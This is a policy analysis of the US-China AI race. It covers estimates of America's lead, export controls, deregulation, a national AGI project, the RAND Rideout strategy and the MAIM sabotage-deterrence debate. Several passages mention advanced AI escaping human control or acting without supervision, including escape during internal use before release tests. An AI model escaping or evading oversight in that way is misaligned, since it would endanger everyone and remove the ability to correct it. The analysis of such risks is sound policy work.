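Several organisations have tried to measure the lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 model, and the Stanford AI Index compared each country's best models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 on general tasks, while *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well it could carry out cyberattacks.

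| Date | What was compared | Size of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| From January 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, by CAISI | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | Best models in the Stanford AI Index | 2.7 per cent in performance |
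| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on general tasks, by Artificial Analysis | Level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, by UK AISI and CAISI | Well behind the newest American models |

The open-weight figure is a rough guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Kimi K3 changed many people's minds. On general tasks, it trailed models that were themselves quite new, such as Fable 5, which had come out only in June. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI" and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. But K3 was well behind on the cyberattack tests, and those results matter more for domination than skill at office work does.

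Percentages can make the US lead over China look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at about 3 per cent in October and called this the lowest on record. If two models score 97 and 94 per cent on a test, the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes, and its developers might need months to halve them.

Estimates in months are also sensitive to the irregular timing of model releases. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137, released the previous September) and o1 (143, released in December). R1 was therefore four months behind counting from o1-mini's release, or one month behind counting from o1's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

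The four-month estimate depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind the frontier in 2026. It also found that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would be about seven months of progress. Either the frontier has sped up or the two methods do not match. These figures also cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies keep better ones to themselves. A lead of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but the true figure could be outside that range.

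### What could widen or close the gap

China's main weakness is computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. For years Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting advanced chips abroad, but an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, may not appear until 2027. These details come from anonymous sources, and companies that want the rule changed have a reason to stress the harm. Ahmed wrote at the end of November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that Chinese models'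 lag could grow to nine months.

Chinese developers can also make better use of the chips they have. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

Distillation has also helped Chinese companies keep up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated methods to learn from American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, K3's poor results on cyberattacks support the accusation. That would make sense, because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, and a distilled model can copy only the answers it is trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become better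 at preventing distillation, which is partly why Zhipu's flagship model is late.

Theft would have a more sudden effect, but it would close only the gap in models and not the gap in computing power.

Open-weight models make it harder for either country to keep a lead to itself. Anyone can build on K3, including American companies, so China would struggle to gain a large lead while its developers keep publishing their best work. But no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and this risk grows as open models get better at hacking, whichever country is ahead.

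### What a slowdown would cost

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect America to lose the race if it slows down misjudge China's capabilities. A distinction that tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* helps test this claim. Some Chinese progress is homegrown, and some comes from America through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models for research. If America slowed down, the homegrown part would continue, but there would be fewer new American advances to copy.

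Nobody has measured how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from their own research, but a rough estimate is possible. Parrack thinks a leading American company might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. Yet Chinese models have stayed several months behind instead of falling further back. If both are right, Chinese companies' own research accounts for only a little over half of their progress, and the rest comes from copying or from the advantage of following someone else's path.

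Based on this estimate, the table shows what would happen if American developers stopped completely for three, six or twelve months and Chinese developers did not. The lead is in months of progress at the usual speed. In the middle case, China catches up to the American frontier at full speed by copying, then continues at half speed because it has nothing left to copy. In the last case, America also prevents copying from the start.

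| American lead at the start | Chinese progress during the halt | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Full speed | US ahead by 1 | China ahead by 2 | China ahead by 8 |
| 4 months | Full speed, then half speed after catching up | US ahead by 1 | China ahead by 1 | China ahead by 4 |
| 4 months | Half speed | US ahead by 2.5 | US ahead by 1 | China ahead by 2 |
| 8 months | Full speed | US ahead by 5 | US ahead by 2 | China ahead by 4 |
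| 8 months | Full speed, then half speed after catching up | US ahead by 5 | US ahead by 2 | China ahead by 2 |
| 8 months | Half speed | US ahead by 6.5 | US ahead by 5 | US ahead by 2 |

America would keep its lead through a three-month halt in every case. It would also keep its lead through a six-month halt if it started eight months ahead or could prevent copying. After a year-long halt, China would be ahead in every case but one. A slowdown would shrink America's lead less than a halt of the same length, so working at half speed for a year would shrink it about as much as stopping for six months.

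America could lose the lead for a while and still win the race. Suppose China were four months ahead after a year and America then resumed at full speed. If China's own research were still only half as fast as America's, America would catch up in another eight months, or sooner if it could copy Chinese models. Parrack argues that pacing may slow America little or not at all overall, because its advantage in computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research.

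These calculations are least reliable when AI is close to improving itself without human help. A four-month Chinese lead would matter little in an ordinary year, but could be decisive if superintelligence were three months away. Parrack also considers whether export controls might fail, or whether China might pool its computers in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Either could speed up Chinese research enough to make a long halt much riskier. During a short slowdown, a government could watch for both and resume work if it noticed either in time.

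## Policies built on the fear of losing

The American government has mostly acted as if losing the race were the main danger, although there is little evidence that China is running a crash programme to build superintelligence. Fear of Chinese supremacy in AI is one of the few beliefs Donald Trump and Joe Biden share, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Their administrations responded to it with quite different policies.

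### What the decision-makers believe

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, President Trump told journalists that America was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also said that robots "are not going to be taking over the world", and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Someone who puts the chance of losing control near zero hardly needs to weigh extinction against domination, because racing seems almost free of risk to them.

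Vice President JD Vance made a different argument in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. This argument relies on the chance that China would keep building while America held back, which is q in the inequality. It does not require the danger to be small.

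Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also sees a lead as bargaining power. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubts that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. That may be true, but Chinese officials who reasoned the same way would want to catch up before agreeing to anything.

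Fear of losing has not prevented all cooperation. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to warn each other of serious AI incidents. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The most direct policy for winning the race is a state programme to build AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project the same priority for supplies as the most urgent military programmes.

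The recommendation makes sense only if the first country to build AGI gains something that a close second does not. It also depends on more money and equipment producing a longer lead, which is doubtful if China can copy or steal much of the result.

A national project could reduce the risk of losing control by ending competition between American companies, but it could also make competition between countries more hostile. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how these effects might offset each other. Suppose five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects, and each team knows only its own capability. The average risk of disaster falls from 72 to 56 per cent if enmity stays the same, but only to 67 per cent if it rises to 1. If every team knows the others' capabilities as well, the rise in enmity cancels the whole benefit, and the risk is 67 per cent both before and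 after the change.

The original Manhattan Project was secret. Congress would probably have to debate and fund its successor in public, and China would learn from this that America considered AGI a decisive weapon.

Two well-known advocates of American leadership in AI, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, have warned against such a project. Schmidt chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. But both co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a crash programme would lead to extreme escalation.

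### Fewer rules for developers

The Trump administration has relied on private companies to win the race and tried to remove rules that might slow them down. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said the model's success showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

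*America's AI Action Plan* followed in July 2025. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state regulation and getting government departments, especially the Pentagon, to adopt AI faster. It also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks. On safety, the administration preferred research and voluntary tests to legal duties. In June 2026 Trump signed another order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

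This approach assumes that safety rules would significantly shrink America's lead. Some would, but many would not. Suppose a law made companies wait a month for tests before releasing each model. If their research continued during the wait, every American release would come a month later, so a six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there. A rule that took up 5 per cent of researchers' time would set research back by at most about 0.6 months a year. A compulsory halt whenever a model crossed a danger threshold could cause a much longer delay.

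The rules that do little to slow research also give limited protection. A test before release does little to prevent a system from escaping while the company is still using it internally. Rules on internal use would protect more against a loss of control, but they would be more likely to slow research.

Deregulation probably makes a loss of control more likely, mainly because it leaves companies with the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. A law would bind all American developers equally, but it would not bind Chinese companies, which is the part of the problem that officials emphasise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The argument is hard to resist partly because hardly anyone who uses it estimates how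 many weeks of delay a particular rule would cause.

### Overriding state laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so several states have written their own. The administration and the leading companies have asked for a single federal standard, saying that conflicting state laws would slow American developers. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

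The first attempt to override these laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans kept trying, as Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* reported that September. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. *Generative Influence* (2026), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter regulation, calls the order one of Trump's marquee AI policies. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and how much states need the money.

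Wanting one set of rules instead of fifty is reasonable. Whether a federal standard would make a loss of control more likely depends on what it contained. If Congress required the same audits and incident reports as the strictest states, companies would have less paperwork and nobody would be less safe. If Congress blocked state laws and put nothing in their place, some developers would lose the only legal duties they have.

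The companies have become less worried about state laws as those laws have grown more alike. In May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill, SB 315, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", because the states set a common standard before Congress does. Illinois enacted the bill in July, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Two of the leading companies evidently do not think such audits would make them lose the race. The audits apply only to large developers, so the companies are unlikely to have supported the bill to hurt smaller competitors.

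### Export controls on chips

Export controls slow the rival down instead of speeding up one's own side. In October 2022, the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The policy assumes that computing power limits what Chinese developers can build, and that China cannot soon replace American chips with its own.

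Under Trump the aim changed. Several of his advisers did not expect AGI soon, which gave them less reason to keep chips from a rival and more reason to win customers. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called the controls "misguided". Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting an "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models.

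The rules then changed repeatedly. The government blocked sales to China of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since November 2026, a new rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Approving the sale of good chips and then restricting the rental of similar ones seems inconsistent.

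Which policy is better for keeping a lead depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, keeping China dependent on American chips could give Washington useful influence. If it is only a few years away, Chinese developers could use those chips to train the models that American officials fear, long before the dependence brought any benefit.

#### Why both camps can support controls

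People who fear losing the race support export controls because the controls preserve America's lead. People who fear that AI will kill everyone can support them too, because a country that is ahead could use its lead to be more cautious. Both groups helped create the policy. Some Biden officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. According to a *WIRED* report cited by Transformer, a few people did key work on the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford.

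Controls lower q in the inequality, so they can weaken the case for racing. But if they convince Chinese leaders that America is trying to win a race to superintelligence, more of those leaders may want to race. This example shows how the result depends on both effects, using Katzke and Futerman's 10 per cent risk for America's project and assuming that China's is equally dangerous.

| | China tries | China succeeds if it tries | China builds it (q) | Racing is better for America |
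|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 25% | 80% | 20% | if k is below 2.25 |
| Controls, intentions unchanged | 25% | 40% | 10% | if k is below 1 |
| Controls double the chance that China tries | 50% | 40% | 20% | if k is below 2.25 |
| Controls triple the chance that China tries | 75% | 40% | 30% | if k is below 3.9 |

If controls halve China's chance of success without changing its intentions, only someone who thinks domination is worse than extinction should want America to race. If the controls also double the chance that China tries, the overall chance that it tries and succeeds stays the same, and if they triple the chance that it tries, the overall chance rises.

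#### Do controls push China into the race?

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which America uses harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for ways to hurt America in return, possibly including pressure on Taiwan. Signs of this pattern appeared on 30 April 2026, two weeks before Trump visited Beijing, when America tightened its restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing protested sharply, according to Marina Zhang (2026), who saw the new restrictions as part of a contest to control the next generation of AI.

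China has also become less willing to depend on American chips. In the summer of 2025, its government summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the company's chips had hidden capabilities, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, argued that the truth of the accusation mattered less than the signal it sent, and predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency. That push could eventually make the controls useless. But Chinese claims of success deserve some skepticism. *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* points out that a flurry of announcements about independence from Nvidia came just before a trade call between Xi and Trump.

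The evidence supports a weaker form of the counterargument. Four years of controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips, but they have not led its government to start a crash programme for superintelligence. The controls also seem to slow Chinese developers, since Moonshot expects much longer gaps between releases if it loses its rented computing power. Chinese intentions could still change, and this is more likely if the American government describes the controls as a way to achieve "global dominance" than if it describes them as a way to buy time for safety.

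Someone also has to use the time that controls provide. Trump wants to keep America's lead and has shown little interest in giving up any of it to be more cautious. Without a plan to slow down, controls still make a Chinese victory less likely, but they do much less to prevent America from losing control of its own AI.

The US government has nevertheless used export-control law to stop AI models in an emergency. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export-control law because there were no AI-specific safety laws. The government was evidently willing to stop its own country's best models when the danger seemed immediate. But a law about foreign access is poorly suited to preventing a loss of control, which could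 happen inside an American data centre without anything leaving the country.

### How companies use the race story

Technology companies have helped spread the fear of losing. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim study how companies have used the story of a race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and looser regulation. Transformer's article presents much of their evidence.

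The fear of losing to China was useful to companies long before anyone expected superintelligence soon. In 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data. He warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition. Defence companies used the same argument to ask for more spending. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

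Companies have since put much more money into politics. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race story is a critical asset for American companies because it brings them government patronage.

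Companies also cite the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says that America needs tighter export controls to stay ahead, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the developers who would buy them. The two policies can't both be the better way to win, so an official learns very little about a proposal from the claim that it would help beat China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

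This is good evidence that companies find the story useful, but it does not show how far their lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, and the 2022 controls went against the interests of Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world. Research organisations also influenced policy, and Open Philanthropy, which gave grants to reduce catastrophic risks, funded two of those that shaped Biden's policy on chips. It is also *Transformer*'s main funder, as the article discloses.

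Lobbying makes a loss of control more likely if it persuades officials to reject safety rules that would have reduced America's lead only slightly. California's failed bill on testing may be an example, because tests before release need not delay research.

### AGI Rideout

A government can take a rival's lead seriously without trying to win the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose that America prepare for the possibility that it will not be the first to build AGI. They think it is dangerous to believe that the first state to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race.

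Frelinger and Mueller take the Cold War as their model. The superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that enough would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. As a result, neither country had much to gain by attacking early or needed to launch its own missiles in a hurry. For AI, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the systems and infrastructure on which American AI depends more resilient, and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. They do not want to restrict the pace of AI progress. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible.

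This strategy suits someone who agrees with James Fearon that a prepared nuclear power could survive a rival's lead. It reduces what the winner gains, which makes restraint easier in Roussel and colleagues' model. America can also start without China's agreement, although China might mistake some of the new defences for preparations to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would reduce the risk of losing control only indirectly, by making governments less afraid of coming second. It would not stop companies from racing each other for profit. A government that wanted to prevent a loss of control would also need safety rules, but it would find them easier to accept if it no longer thought a few months' delay could end the country's independence.

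Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason for resilience. He expects AI accidents to become normal, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into complicated systems where one failure can quickly cause another. National power therefore depends on how much benefit from AI remains after subtracting the harm from accidents.

Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, while a rival starts two years later, gains the same but loses only 10. The first country keeps 60 a year and the second keeps 90, so the second catches up six years after the first began and then pulls ahead. Jackson concludes that good risk management could let a country that starts behind win the longer competition. A government that cares only about winning can still have a reason to pay for safety.

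The argument works best for accidents that countries can recover from, and Jackson applies it to futures between abundance and catastrophe. If the first superintelligence gave its builder a decisive advantage within months, the slower country might never catch up. If it escaped control, it might destroy both countries, even if one had managed the smaller accidents well.

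## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI could also try to prevent that lead by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as a way to avoid choosing between risking everyone's death and losing the race.

MAIM draws on both fears about the race. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state. A government that sees a rival getting close therefore has a reason to disable the project, however hard it thinks alignment is. It does not have to weigh extinction against domination, because stopping the project prevents both. The rival can foresee this, and may not start a project it expects to be sabotaged.

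People who mainly feared omnicide had already suggested attacking data centres. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The simplest form of MAIM, by contrast, needs no treaty, because each state acts in its own defence.

### From detection to attack

A state first has to notice a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this is feasible because the most advanced AI needs data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Most AI companies' security is also too weak to keep out a well-equipped state.

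The state then needs a threshold for acting. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive advantage. Humans would be supervising least at that point, so acting at this threshold also guards against losing control.

If the rival crosses the threshold, the response escalates in steps. It might begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threats against other things the rival values. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down.

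Several measures are supposed to keep this from escalating. Governments would discuss their thresholds in advance, allow some inspection of their projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work could put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of computer security. It would be hard to persuade any government to deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to attack in this way.

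### MAIM and nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, in which each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM shares any of them. The table pairs their doubts with answers that Hendrycks and Khoja give or that follow from their argument.

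| Nuclear deterrence | Doubt about MAIM | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI advances gradually, so no single step is clearly too far | Automated AI research can serve as a trigger, and vague threats can also deter |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A state could hide data centres or misjudge what a rival's AI can do | Large projects are hard to hide, and inspections could help |
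| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it |
| The victim can still retaliate | AI might disarm the victim first | States would sabotage the project before it could do so |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Developers could rebuild data centres or train AI elsewhere | Rebuilding takes time, and today's projects are easy to disrupt |
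| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape control | This gives even allies a reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few officials think about AI in this way | Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. They think MAIM has more in common with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas America and China both have them.

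In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to gain from striking first, but under MAIM both would always have to be ready to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it.

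Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have these fears in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed thresholds and gradual steps would make them less dangerous. They are probably right that MAIM did not create the problem. But a government that announces it will attack gives its rival a reason to hide its work, which makes misjudgement more likely.

### Can rivals see the threshold?

David Abecassis, like Yudkowsky, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the threshold. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the threshold, rivals must be able to tell when a state has crossed it, and everyone must know where it is.

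Abecassis thinks automated AI research makes a poor threshold for sabotage. A state could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming also speeds up AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also warns that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

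A 2026 review by METR supports these doubts. After reviewing Anthropic's risk report, METR could say only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a firmer conclusion with worse information before it could justify an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

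Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require a precise threshold. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. America is also deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. Ambiguous threats can work, but everyone would notice a national blackout or an invasion of Taiwan, while a rival might not notice that a company's last human researchers had stopped making the decisions.

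They also disagree about how much time rivals would have to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks that threshold still leaves little margin for error. He would move it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have longer to respond, but the earlier threshold would also delay many harmless uses of AI and bring MAIM close to an enforced moratorium.

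### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, or by punishment, which makes the state regret the project even if it succeeds. MAIM relies first on denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage is reliable enough to achieve it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other. Both projects slowed, but he had yet to see one stop. He admits this is a small sample, and players' decisions are weak evidence of what real attacks would do.

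Mazarr and his colleagues think neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state might as well pursue its project, because it would lose roughly as much by giving it up as it would to sabotage.

A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. Suppose a decisive advantage is worth 1 to a state, and having its project sabotaged leaves it worse off by L than if it had never started. If the state cares only about winning, it should try unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 1/(1 + L). If it would lose only money worth a tenth of the prize, L is 0.1 and sabotage must succeed at least 91 per cent of the time to deter it. If it also expects a punishment as bad as winning is good, L is about 1 and a 50 per cent chance is enough. The threat of sabotage alone therefore deters only if sabotage is almost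 certain to work, while adding punishment makes deterrence easier but war more likely. A state that also feared losing control of its own AI would be easier to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might avoid the most dangerous methods because they were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn what it intended. This is a reasonable defence, since delaying the rival could give safety research more time. But Mazarr points out that a state that finishes before anyone attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The threat therefore also gives the rival a reason to hurry, and a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its AI.

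### What happens if states protect their projects?

MAIM works only while states can sabotage each other's projects. Data centres are easy targets today, but a government could disperse its computers or move them into protected sites. If America started doing this, China might conclude that it would soon lose its only way of stopping an American superintelligence. The months before the protection was complete could then be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid heavy protection, although a state that has just suffered an attack would find that advice hard to follow.

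Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also cautious. They list "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" as an alternative to racing, and they count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI.

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. America and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and America would hide, disperse and defend its own so that nobody would gain by striking first. America would also watch China's progress closely and avoid falling far behind. This resembles Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of preparing America for a rival's lead.

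Which approach is safer depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains power over the others. If he is right, well-protected projects are reassuring. But if one country could pull far ahead within a few months, its rivals would see protection as preparation for doing so, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

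### The chance that MAIM slows the race

Delaney estimated how likely MAIM is to work by imagining that America leads and China tries to stop it. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that America would back down.

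| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and America does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and America backs down | 25% |

Delaney counts only the last result as a success for MAIM. The third result is the most alarming, because two nuclear powers would be in an escalating conflict that neither was willing to end. The figures are his personal judgements, and he notes that they affect one another. For example, China is more likely to attack if it expects America to give way.

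Whether a 25 per cent chance of success is worth the danger depends partly on how hard alignment is. Suppose threats of sabotage lowered the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but raised the risk of nuclear war by 5 points. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than nuclear war should accept that trade-off. But anyone who expects alignment to be easy would doubt that the threats lowered the risk of extinction by nearly that much, and would see mainly the added risk of war.

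### Why a losing state might attack first

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought such wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power. A government could reason the same way about AI even if no one had proposed MAIM. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash consider a second motive. A state might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for itself as well as to deny them to others.

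Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it saw no chance of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country may have a stronger motive to act than China, which could hope to catch up.

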